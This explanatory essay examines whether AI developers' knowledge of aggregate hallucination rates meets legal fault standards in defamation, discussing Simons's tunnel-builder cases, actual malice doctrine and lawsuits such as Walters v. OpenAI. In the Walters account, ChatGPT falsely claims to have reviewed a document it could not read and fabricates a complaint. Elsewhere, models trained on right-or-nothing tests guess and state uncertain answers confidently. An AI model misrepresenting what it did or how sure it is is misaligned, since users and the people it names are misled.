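# Aggregate Error Rates and Knowledge of Particular Falsehoods in Judging AI Developers' Fault

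## What AI developers know about errors, and what fault means in law

Whether someone is legally responsible for publishing a false and damaging statement often depends on fault, meaning what they intended, what they knew, or how much care they took. Some tests of fault require a court to decide whether the speaker knew that a particular statement was false, or seriously doubted it. These tests are poorly suited to companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies measure how often their systems state falsehoods, and sometimes publish the results, but they rarely know which statements are false. Most of the lawsuits that raise this problem so far are American and concern defamation, the publication of a false statement that harms someone's reputation.

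In one of them, James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the language-model summaries at the top of Google's search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in late May 2025 an Overview described him as serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia, and that a later one said the sentence was for murdering three women. He also alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such claims. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026, but Keene has yet to prove any of the allegations.

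Google's software composes an Overview when someone searches, so ordinarily no employee would have read those sentences before a member of the public did. Google did know that its AI tools make mistakes. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued the company over what he says are fabricated criminal records and sexual assault accusations, and Google has replied that the tools displayed warnings about possible inaccuracies, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in July the court refused Google's request to dismiss the suit. A general warning is good evidence that Google expected errors, but not that anyone there knew of an error about James Keene.

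### How a language model comes to state something false

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. If q is the user's question and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the tokens of an answer, the probability that the model produces the whole answer is

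P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

This is the probability that the model will write the answer, which is a different thing from the probability that the answer is true.

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts well how existing text continues. They then train it further to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly. A fact that appears in thousands of documents strongly affects the settings. The career of a local businessman may appear in two documents or in none, but the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token and will still write something. The text is fluent because the model was trained on many sentences about businessmen. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact in this way.

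Other errors mix facts about different people. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The law firm Haynes Boone puts the claim at $25 million. Bing's summary introduced the educator, then continued with "however" and gave the other man's eighteen-year prison sentence. Nearly every detail was true of one man or the other. Searching the web before answering gives a model some of the facts it lacks, but the model still composes the answer. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that an AI Overview reported a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. The company says that there was no such lawsuit and that the sources the Overview cited did not support the claim.

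Guessing causes some of the remaining errors, and developers contribute to it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so training it to score well on such a test trains it to guess. If a wrong answer also loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half. The wording of an answer doesn't reliably show whether it is a guess. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it.

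### How developers measure error rates

The simplest way to measure a model's error rate is to ask it questions with known answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, does this across business, law, health, software and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, and declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of all the questions incorrectly.

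Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers, rather than partial answers or non-answers, among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. For Fable 5.1 that works out to 22 out of 32, or about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 therefore answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also gave more wrong answers. Anyone who quotes an error rate in court will have to say which measure they are using.

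The choice of questions also affects the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version of the test, equivalent to 57 on the other scale. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which probably explains most of the drop to 46. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than the previous Mythos model, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

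Questions in a test like this are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers also study real conversations. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the new model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It recorded whether the model made any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were prone to error.

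A broader sample of traffic gets closer to the ordinary rate. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers models from 2025, put the share of incorrect claims at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 9.6% for gpt-5-main, and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim at 4.8% and 11.6%. Accuracy per claim and accuracy per response can improve by quite different amounts. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 in April 2026, on conversations that users had flagged, it reported that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct but that responses contained an error only 3% less often. The improvement per response was smaller because the newer model made more claims in each one.

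Developers can also estimate error rates before they release a model. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations, had the unreleased model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. With enough conversations, this method can estimate the rates of very rare events, such as harassment policy violations, which occurred in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but says the automated judge for that category has lower precision. Precision here is the share of flagged outputs that really are false, so some of the statements the judge flags will be true.

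### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank kinds of fault from the most blameworthy to the least, with liability without fault at the bottom. Each example below uses a fictional newspaper that wrongly reports that a shopkeeper stole from a charity.

| Level | What it means for a speaker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The speaker wants to cause the harm. | The editor makes up the theft to ruin the shopkeeper. |
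| Knowledge | The speaker knows that the statement is false, whatever the motive. | The editor knows that the story is false and prints it because it will sell. |
| Recklessness | The speaker is aware of a serious risk of falsehood and goes ahead. | The editor thinks the source is probably lying and prints the story unchecked. |
| Negligence | The speaker takes less care than a reasonable person would. | The editor believes the story but skips a phone call that a careful editor would make. |
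| Strict liability | Fault is irrelevant. | The editor checks everything properly, the story is false anyway, and the newspaper pays. |

Intent, knowledge and recklessness depend on the speaker's actual state of mind. An honest editor who never suspected the story was false has none of them, even if trusting the source was foolish. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, so an editor can be negligent without ever doubting the story. This difference matters for an AI developer because a company can know a great deal about its error rate without ever having thought about the shopkeeper.

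### Defamation and public figures in US law

A plaintiff in an American defamation case has to establish four things, which Quinn Emanuel lists as follows:

1. The defendant published the statement to a third party.
2. It was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff.
3. The defendant acted with the required degree of fault.
4. The statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

If a court treats the company as the speaker, a chatbot's reply to a single user may be enough to count as publication. Falsity is seldom in dispute when a chatbot has invented a criminal record. Quinn Emanuel calls fault the largest obstacle for plaintiffs in AI cases, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* in 2025 partly for lack of fault. Developers may have a separate defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects website operators from liability for content that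 someone else provides. Courts have not settled whether text from a company's own model counts as someone else's.

A private plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant was negligent, but a public figure has to prove a higher level of fault called actual malice. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will, despite its name.

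The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over a civil rights advertisement that contained some factual errors, and the US Supreme Court threw out the award. The Court reasoned that people who argue about public affairs will inevitably get some facts wrong, and that if any mistake could ruin them, they would keep quiet about true things as well. The decision covered public officials, and the Court extended it to other public figures in 1967. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court explained why private plaintiffs should have to prove less. It said that public figures can usually answer a falsehood through the press, and that most of them sought a public role and accepted the scrutiny that goes with it. *Gertz* left the states free to set the standard for private plaintiffs, as long as they did not impose liability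 without fault on publishers and broadcasters, and most states chose negligence.

The argument about answering back applies poorly to chatbots. A senator can hold a press conference about a newspaper story, but will probably never hear of a falsehood that a chatbot told one user in private. The worry about silencing true speech is more relevant, since a developer who feared ruinous damages could make its model refuse to discuss real people.

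If a statement concerns a public matter, private plaintiffs may also need to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, which compensate for harm to reputation without proof of actual loss. Under English law, by contrast, the claimant generally does not have to prove fault, and the publisher has to establish a defence such as truth or public interest.

### Aggregate and instance-level knowledge

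Aggregate error knowledge means knowing roughly what share of a system's outputs are false without knowing which ones. Instance-level knowledge means knowing, or having strong specific reason to believe, that one identified output is false. If K stands for "the developer knows that" and F(x) for "output x is false", aggregate knowledge includes K(∃x F(x)), the knowledge that some output is false. Instance-level knowledge in its full form is ∃x K(F(x)), which means that there is some output the developer knows to be false. A developer can satisfy the first formula for years without satisfying the second.

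Suppose a service makes 1,000,000 checkable statements about named people every day, and its developer knows that 2% of them are false. The developer then knows that today's output contains about 20,000 falsehoods, but it cannot identify any of them. It knows only that any particular statement is 98% likely to be true.

The developer might have learned the rate from an audit in which staff drew 10,000 statements at random from last month's output, checked each one, and found 200 false. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.0014, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, or 17,000 to 23,000 falsehoods a day. The staff now have instance-level knowledge of 200 old falsehoods, which they can correct, but not of any of today's. An audit ten times as large would narrow the range to between 19,100 and 20,900 a day, but today's falsehoods would be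 just as hard to pick out. To find them all by hand, staff would have to check all of the day's million statements. At five minutes each, that would take about 83,000 hours a day, or more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

A developer can also learn the error rates for narrower groups of statements. It may discover that 10% of its system's statements about a person are false when that person shares a name with a convicted criminal, as Jeffery Battle nearly did. This suggests where to put extra checks, but it is still a rate, and nine in ten of the statements in that group are true.

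## Statistical knowledge and individualized knowledge

Builders and railway companies could predict injuries long before AI developers could measure hallucinations. A firm that digs a long tunnel knows from past projects that some of its workers will get hurt, but not which ones. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence and defamation), asked why people judge such a firm much less harshly than someone who knowingly injures one particular person. Simons uses the term "statistical knowledge" for knowing that an activity will harm someone, and "individualized knowledge" for knowing that an act will harm a particular victim. He defends the distinction, with some qualifications, mostly through cases of physical injury.

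### Clara, Agatha, Bertha and Eleanor

Clara sees a man in front of her car and drives over him. Even if she has nothing against him, knowing that she will hit him is enough to make her conduct very serious. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, classes a killing as murder if the killer acted on purpose or knowingly.

Agatha is in charge of building a tunnel. She takes all reasonable precautions but still expects about a dozen workers to be injured before it opens. If the tunnel is worth building, most people would say she does nothing wrong. Yet she can be as sure of a dozen injuries as Clara is of one, so certainty can't explain why Clara seems so much worse. The number of victims can't explain it either, since Agatha's project has more.

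Bertha builds a similar tunnel but takes fewer precautions than she should. She is at fault, and if she realises how dangerous her site is, she may be reckless. But she and Agatha both know that there will be injuries, so this knowledge can't explain why Bertha's conduct is worse. If Agatha expects 12 injuries and Bertha expects 20, Bertha did wrong by skipping the precautions that would have prevented the other eight.

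Eleanor also works in construction, and she goes ahead with her project knowing that it will crush a particular worker. Her project may be as useful as Agatha's and may injure fewer people, but she seems about as culpable as Clara. Her case therefore rules out the possibility that people are simply more tolerant of building projects than of bad driving.

The notation for AI outputs fits these cases if F(x) now means "person x will suffer an injury". Agatha and Bertha satisfy K(∃x F(x)), because they know that there will be a victim. Clara and Eleanor satisfy ∃x K(F(x)), because there is a person whom they know they will injure.

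### Repetition and numbers

Simons's explanation starts from two principles of invariance, which hold that neither repeating an act nor exposing more people to the same risk by itself makes someone more culpable.

Take a taxi company whose drivers are careful, and suppose that each trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. A driver who makes one trip is plainly not to blame for taking that chance. Over a million trips the company should expect ten serious injuries, and the probability of at least one is

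1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995.

The company is therefore almost certain that its trips will injure someone. But its owner would struggle to say which trip was wrong, since each was as careful and as useful as the single trip that nobody objected to. If a trip brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a harm H, it is worth making when B > pH. For n similar trips, the benefit is nB and the expected harm is npH, so the benefit exceeds the expected harm for n trips whenever it does for one.

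The same reasoning applies to the number of people at risk. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in 1 of every 100,000 people. A doctor who gives it to one patient will probably not see a reaction, while a health service that gives it to ten million people should expect about 100 reactions. If the doctor is right to offer the vaccine, it would be strange to accuse the health service of knowingly injuring 100 people for offering it on the same terms.

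The words "by itself" matter because scale can change what precautions are reasonable. A $1 million safety device may cost too much for a firm that builds one short tunnel but very little per tunnel for a firm that builds fifty. The larger firm may then be at fault for not buying it. A larger number of negligent acts also causes more harm and leads to more damages. The invariance principles rule out only the inference from "this company has done it a million times" to "this company has done something worse than negligence".

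### Risk concentrated on one person

The invariance principles explain why a dozen expected injuries don't make Agatha culpable, but not why Clara's and Eleanor's conduct is so bad. Simons therefore adds a principle of special stringency, which makes it much harder to justify imposing a highly concentrated risk on one person than spreading small risks across many people. In his example, someone rushing a patient to hospital may be justified in slightly increasing the danger to everyone along the route, but not in running over a person who is in the way.

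The contrast remains even when both cases involve the same numbers of deaths and lives saved. Suppose that driving faster on 10,000 urgent journeys lets an ambulance service save five patients who would otherwise have died, but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per journey of killing a pedestrian, so the service expects one such death. Many people would accept that policy, but few would accept a driver who deliberately ran over and killed one pedestrian to save five patients.

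One reason for the difference is that a pedestrian may need an ambulance next year. The policy exposes each resident to a small risk but gives them a larger chance of rescue, so each has a reason to agree to it in advance. The person lying in the road has no such reason. This defence is weaker when the people at risk get nothing in return, a problem that *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2026) examines in American environmental regulation. Someone who breathes pollution from a nearby factory may gain nothing worthwhile from the factory, whereas Agatha's workers at least receive wages.

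The idea of concentrated risk is also puzzling. An observer who knew every fact about the ambulance journeys would know which pedestrian was going to die. For that observer, this person's risk was always 1 and everyone else's was 0, so the risk was never spread out. Johnson's *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011) discusses the same difficulty in American criminal law, where several theorists have concluded that objective probabilities of harm don't exist. Johnson cites Simons, among others, for the point that every risk is objectively either zero or one.

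Johnson proposes calculating the probability from what the person acting knew. Under the Model Penal Code, courts must assess risk using "the circumstances known to" that person, and Johnson argues that knowledge here is narrower than belief. Mistaken beliefs don't count, and neither do facts the person was unaware of. American courts use a similar test when they ask whether the facts known to a police officer justified a search. On this approach, the ambulance service imposes a small risk on each pedestrian because it doesn't know which one will die, whereas Clara knows that the person at risk is the man in front of her car.

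### The Restatement's builders, railways and knife makers

American tort law has faced the same question in defining intent. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which don't bind courts but often influence them. Under Section 1 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the volume on physical and emotional harm, a person intends a consequence if they act to produce it or if they know it is substantially certain to result. Read literally, this definition would mean that Agatha intends to injure her workers.

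A comment to section 1 rejects this reading. It gives three examples of parties who do not intentionally cause the injuries they expect: a landowner who can confidently predict that workers will be seriously injured building a high-rise, a railway company that is sure its operations will injure people over time, and a knife manufacturer that knows some customers will cut themselves. The comment would limit the substantial-certainty test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims in a localized area.

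The mention of a small class makes this rule somewhat broader than Simons's idea of a particular victim. A man who throws a grenade into a room with five people in it may not know which of them it will kill, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. According to the comment, the test also becomes less persuasive as the victims get harder to identify and the period gets longer. The high-rise example shows that the Institute did not mean the exception to reach very far, since a building site is also a localized area and its workforce may be fairly small.

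The classification matters because most American states bar employees from suing their employers over workplace accidents and give them insurance payments instead, with an exception for intentional injury. If predicting accidents amounted to intending them, the exception could allow lawsuits over many ordinary accidents. The knife maker and the railway can still be liable for negligence, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even without negligence. The comment deals only with intent in cases of bodily and emotional injury. Defamation has its own rules on fault, so a court would have to borrow the comment's reasoning to apply it there.

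### Are statistical victims any less real?

By the time Agatha's tunnel opens, a dozen actual people will have broken bones. Lisa Heinzerling, an American environmental lawyer, has built two articles around this kind of objection. *The Rights of Statistical People* (Heinzerling 2000) attacked how US agencies weigh deaths against costs when they regulate pollution and other dangers. The law doesn't let a man shoot somebody even if the death is worth $10 million to him and official estimates value a life at less. Yet agencies priced "statistical" lives before anyone had died. The Environmental Protection Agency used $5.8 million per life and the Department of Transportation $2.5 million.

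Heinzerling considers two meanings of a statistical life. The first is the life of someone who is expected to die but cannot yet be identified. She doubts that people care less about such victims because they are unidentified. She thinks people care more about victims they can identify with, and that a rule based on this reaction could give official approval to apathy or prejudice. The second meaning concerns uncertainty about the number of deaths. This uncertainty does not explain the pricing of statistical lives, because the amount people would pay for safety does not measure how good an agency's risk estimate is.

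On the other meaning, a statistical life is only a sum of small risks, so there is no person to have rights. Heinzerling replies that the analysts themselves adjust its value for the number of years of life a regulation would save, which makes sense only if they are thinking about somebody's life.

In *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law* (2006), Heinzerling argues that cost-benefit analysis violates a specific, deeply embedded moral value, the rule against knowingly killing people. Simons takes up her point that the victims behind the statistics are real people. If a company knows that its pollution will kill ten people, Heinzerling sees no good reason to excuse it because it doesn't know their names.

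Heinzerling is clearly right that the victims are real, which is a good reason to demand precautions and compensation. It is a weaker reason to conclude that Agatha is as culpable as Eleanor. A ban on every activity that is certain to kill somebody would close the railways and stop the ambulances, leaving many of the people it was meant to protect worse off. Pollution supports Heinzerling's argument better because the people it kills may have gained nothing from the factory.

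She points out that one can describe anyone in danger in either statistical or individual terms. Suppose Agatha says that she doesn't know who will get hurt. A critic could answer that she does know, because it will be the worker nearest to the first rockfall. This description fits only one person, and Agatha can be nearly certain that it will fit somebody. If individualized knowledge required only a description, Agatha would have it.

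But Agatha can't act on that description, because she doesn't know when or where the first rockfall will happen and so can't move the worker out of the way. Suppose instead she learns that someone is behind a wall she is about to demolish. She may not know the person's name, or even which of her hundred workers it is, but she can stop the demolition. That makes her position much closer to Eleanor's. The test is whether she can pick out the person at the time in a way that would let her avoid the harm. She doesn't need a name to do that, and Clara presumably didn't know the name of the man in front of her car.

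The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell also reject the distinction, but for a different reason. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) they argue that people should judge legal rules only by how they affect well-being. This is a form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes ultimately matter, so a death is equally bad whether or not anyone could have identified the victim beforehand. Kaplow and Shavell can accept the invariance principles, since the calculation for a million taxi trips gives the same answer as the calculation for one, but they reject special stringency as a basic moral rule. Heinzerling wants to give statistical victims the special protection that identified victims already have, whereas a strict consequentialist denies that identified victims are owed any.

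A consequentialist could still support a harsher rule for Eleanor in practice. Avoiding a known danger to one worker usually requires little sacrifice, because she could stop work for an hour, while eliminating every injury might mean abandoning the tunnel. People who are willing to crush someone they can see may also be more dangerous in general. The two views conflict when stopping would require a great sacrifice. Kaplow and Shavell's approach would then allow Eleanor to continue if the benefit was large enough, while the special stringency principle would usually forbid it. Most people agree with Simons here, as the ambulance example suggests, but someone who thinks moral intuitions are unreliable won't find that decisive.

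Simons thinks statistical knowledge is less serious than individualized knowledge, except when the activity is extremely unjustifiable. Someone who poisons a single bottle on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will drink it, and any one customer runs only a small risk. But poisoning the bottle has no justification, and it would be ridiculous to judge the poisoner like a careful builder. Agatha is protected from blame partly because her tunnel is worth having and she builds it properly.

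### Applying the distinction to false statements

Injuries result from what a builder does, but a false statement is already false when the speaker publishes it. Lawyers call this kind of fact a circumstance. Simons discusses knowledge of circumstances using the example of an employer who has 100,000 workers and is sure that some are undocumented, meaning that they have no legal permission to work. US law penalises employers who hire a person knowing that the person lacks permission. This employer's knowledge is statistical, because there is no particular worker whom the employer knows to be undocumented.

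Applying Simons's analysis to chatbots' falsehoods is an inference, since he was not writing about chatbots. But his employer looks a lot like an AI developer. If each of 100,000 workers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being undocumented, the employer should expect about 100 undocumented workers, and the chance that there are none is effectively zero. Yet any given worker is 99.9% likely to be documented. The employer couldn't use the overall figure to decide whom to dismiss, and dismissing everyone would wrong about 99,900 people. A developer whose system makes a million statements a day, 2% of them false, has the same difficulty. Switching the system off would prevent 20,000 falsehoods a day but also lose 980,000 true statements.

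The invariance principles apply here too. A small service that makes 1,000 statements a day with a 2% error rate produces 20 falsehoods, and the large one produces 1,000 times as many. Both are practically certain to produce a falsehood on any given day. Unless their size affects which precautions they can afford, the large developer is no more culpable for its error rate than the small one. Likewise, a newspaper that prints tens of thousands of stories a year can be sure that some of them contain errors. If that amounted to knowing falsehood, every large American newspaper would lose the protection that *New York Times v. Sullivan* was supposed to give it.

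One important difference between a developer and the employer is that the developer's own system composes the falsehood, whereas the employer didn't make anyone undocumented. Authorship is usually strong evidence of knowledge. For example, an editor who invents a theft knows that it didn't happen. But when a model falsely writes that a businessman went to prison, no employee at the developer has had the thought that he didn't. Authorship does make it harder for the developer to blame a source, and it means that the developer creates the danger rather than failing to detect it. But Agatha also creates the danger in her tunnel, and she has only statistical knowledge. So the system's authorship is a reason to ask whether the developer was careful enough, but it doesn't show that anyone knew the sentence was false.

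Another difference is that a defamatory statement harms a particular person, whose name is often in the text. When an AI Overview says that James Keene is serving a life sentence, the potential victim is identified, which makes the developer look more like Eleanor. But the developer can't tell from his name that the statement is false. If 2% of such statements are false and the developer knows nothing else about this one, the risk to Keene given what it knows is still 2%. Someone who looked up the facts would put the probability at 0 or 1, as in Johnson's puzzle, but nobody at the developer has done so.

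Risk can nevertheless build up around one person. Take the 10% error rate for people who share a name with a convicted criminal, and suppose the developer knows that its system has made 50 different statements about one such man. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the statements is false is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995.

The developer would then be almost certain that it had published something false about a man it could name, but it would not know which statement was false. It would have individualized knowledge of the victim but only aggregate knowledge of the false statements. However, errors about one person are often not independent. If all 50 statements repeated one claim, the probability that at least one was false would still be only 10%.

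In the case of 50 independent statements, the special stringency principle would support strong precautions for this man, such as checking everything the system writes about him. He is also a particular victim in the Restatement's sense, at least if a false statement is likely to harm him. The actual malice test in American defamation law is narrower, because it concerns the speaker's state of mind about the statement the plaintiff is suing over. The developer would still think each statement was probably true.

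The person a chatbot defames is often not its user. Agatha's workers chose their jobs and the knife maker's customers wanted knives, but a businessman may never have used the chatbot that told a stranger he was a thief. He resembles Waisman's factory neighbour. Some people in his position benefit indirectly because they use similar services, but they had no chance to refuse the risk. This weakens the argument that the product's usefulness makes the developer's errors acceptable, and it strengthens the case for making the developer compensate him even if it was careful. It doesn't affect whether the developer knew that the statement was false.

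The developer's best opportunity to prevent the harm comes after the system writes an answer and before anyone reads it. The developer can hold back the answer, compare it with the cited source, and change or block it, whereas Agatha can't inspect accidents before they happen. Employers can check too, and US law requires them to examine each new worker's documents, so an employer who has done that may be left with only the forgeries it couldn't detect. A developer that releases answers without any check is in a weaker position than that employer, and if an easy check would have caught many of the falsehoods, the developer looks more like Bertha than Agatha.

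Staff couldn't check a million statements a day by hand, so most checks would have to be automatic. A check on an answer about Keene could show the developer that the Wikipedia article cited for his life sentence doesn't mention one. The developer might not then know that the claim was false, but it would have a specific reason to doubt a particular statement about a named man, and it could still withhold the answer. If it published the answer anyway, its position would be much closer to Eleanor's than to Agatha's.

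## What it takes to know that a particular statement is false

An automatic check can give a developer a specific reason to doubt one statement about one person. If that person is a public figure and sues in the United States, the court has to decide whether the doubt was serious enough to count as actual malice. The Supreme Court worked out the test in three cases in the 1960s, and in 2025 a Georgia judge applied it to ChatGPT.

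### The actual malice test

In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, Justice William Brennan (1964) counted publishing a falsehood with "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not" as actual malice, but left open how careless a publisher had to be. Eight months later, in *Garrison v. Louisiana*, Brennan (1964) described the standard more fully. The district attorney of New Orleans had called eight local judges lazy and inefficient and hinted that racketeers influenced them. A Louisiana court convicted him of criminal defamation under a law that punished false statements if the speaker acted out of ill will or had no reasonable belief in their truth. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish false criticisms of officials only if the speaker made them with a "high degree of awareness of their probable falsity", even if the speaker hated the officials.

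The phrase "serious doubts" comes from a lawsuit over a televised speech. In June 1962 St. Amant, a political candidate in Louisiana, read out sworn answers that a union member had given to his questions. One answer suggested that money had passed from the union's president to a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson. The suggestion was false, and Thompson won $5,000. Louisiana's highest court upheld the award because St. Amant knew nothing about Thompson himself, hadn't checked with people at the union office, and hadn't considered whether he was defaming anyone.

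In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Thompson could not win just by showing that a prudent person would have investigated before publishing. He had to show that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication". The evidence suggested that St. Amant had no such doubts, since he had known his informant for eight months, had verified other parts of the man's information, and thought the man was risking his safety by speaking out. Justice Abe Fortas dissented, arguing that anyone who broadcasts an accusation like St. Amant's has a duty to check it first. The majority acknowledged the complaint that their test "puts a premium on ignorance", but thought that a standard of ordinary care would deter people from discussing public officials.

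A publisher can't win simply by swearing that he believed the story. The Court said a jury would probably reject such testimony if, for example, the publisher made the story up, took it entirely from an unverified anonymous phone call, or printed something so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it. A jury may also find recklessness if there were obvious reasons to distrust the informant. *Actual Malice Practice Guide* (Kimrey, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a handbook for lawyers who defend the media, collects later cases on how to prove a publisher's state of mind at the time of publication. The plaintiff may use circumstantial evidence, because defendants rarely admit to doubts, but the evidence must be clear and convincing, which is a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not".

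"Probable falsity" suggests that the publisher must think the statement is more likely false than true. "Serious doubts" suggests a lower threshold, since a person can seriously doubt a story that they think is 70% likely to be true. The Court used both phrases for the same test and said that no single definition could cover every case, so there is no official threshold. But the probability has to be the publisher's own estimate, not the one a careful editor would have made.

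### Fraud and unjustified confidence

American fraud law is stricter about overstated confidence. Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that it is false, lacks the confidence in it that they state or imply, or knows that they lack the basis for it that they state or imply. Suppose the seller of a house sincerely thinks the roof is sound but tells a buyer that an inspector approved it last month, when no inspector has been there. If the roof leaks, the seller may have committed fraud despite that sincere belief, because they lied about their basis for vouching for the roof.

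Knowing an aggregate error rate could matter more under this rule. If a company advertises that all its chatbot's answers about criminal records come from court files, knowing that none do, it knows that it lacks the basis it claims for each answer, even if it couldn't identify a single false one. By contrast, a company that says its chatbot's answers are usually right, and knows that 98% of them are, has implied no more confidence than it has.

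But the rule is of little use to someone whom a chatbot defames. Fraud law compensates people who lose money by relying on a false statement, such as the buyer of the house. A businessman whom a chatbot calls a thief doesn't rely on the accusation, which he probably knows is false. If he is a public figure suing for defamation, he has to show that the developer doubted the accusation, and evidence that the chatbot sounded too confident won't be enough.

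### ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board, had a press release about the lawsuit and a link to the complaint, which set out the foundation's accusations. He asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange step by step.

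Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new chat and pasted in only the link. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and its first reply was that it couldn't read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, the output included an apology, a claim to have reviewed the document, and a summary about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. He asked once more whether ChatGPT could read the link. The answer was yes, and the new summary named Mark Walters as the embezzler.

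Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host and had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years. He had never been the foundation's treasurer. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT also generated the complete text of a complaint in a nonexistent lawsuit, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Riehl looked up the case number, which belonged to an unrelated case, and then phoned Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him that the story was made up. Riehl had established this within about an hour and a half, and he never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, but the error didn't recur.

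Walters sued OpenAI a month later without asking it for a correction. Judge Tracie Cason let the case proceed in January 2024 without giving detailed reasons, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. In May 2025 she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts are enough to decide it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's account of the decision, lists three independent grounds:

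1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the accusation as a statement of fact.
2. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was even negligent, and as a public figure he needed to prove actual malice.
3. Walters had no damages to recover, because he had testified that the accusation did him no harm.

Walters had disputed that he was a public figure for this purpose. He accepted that he was well known among gun-rights supporters, but said there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one. His objection is reasonable, because a defendant shouldn't be able to create the controversy that gives it extra protection. Cason nevertheless held that Walters's large audience and his prominence as a commentator on gun rights were enough to make him a public figure.

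### The negligence ruling

In Georgia, a publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience of its profession. Walters presented no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, testified that the company had made extensive efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters called no expert to contradict him.

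Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew that ChatGPT would make things up. The law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's answer that, on this view, a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every error, no matter how careful it was. She wrote that this would be strict liability, and she was right. If knowing that some errors will occur were enough for negligence, the tunnel builder Agatha would be negligent however many precautions she took.

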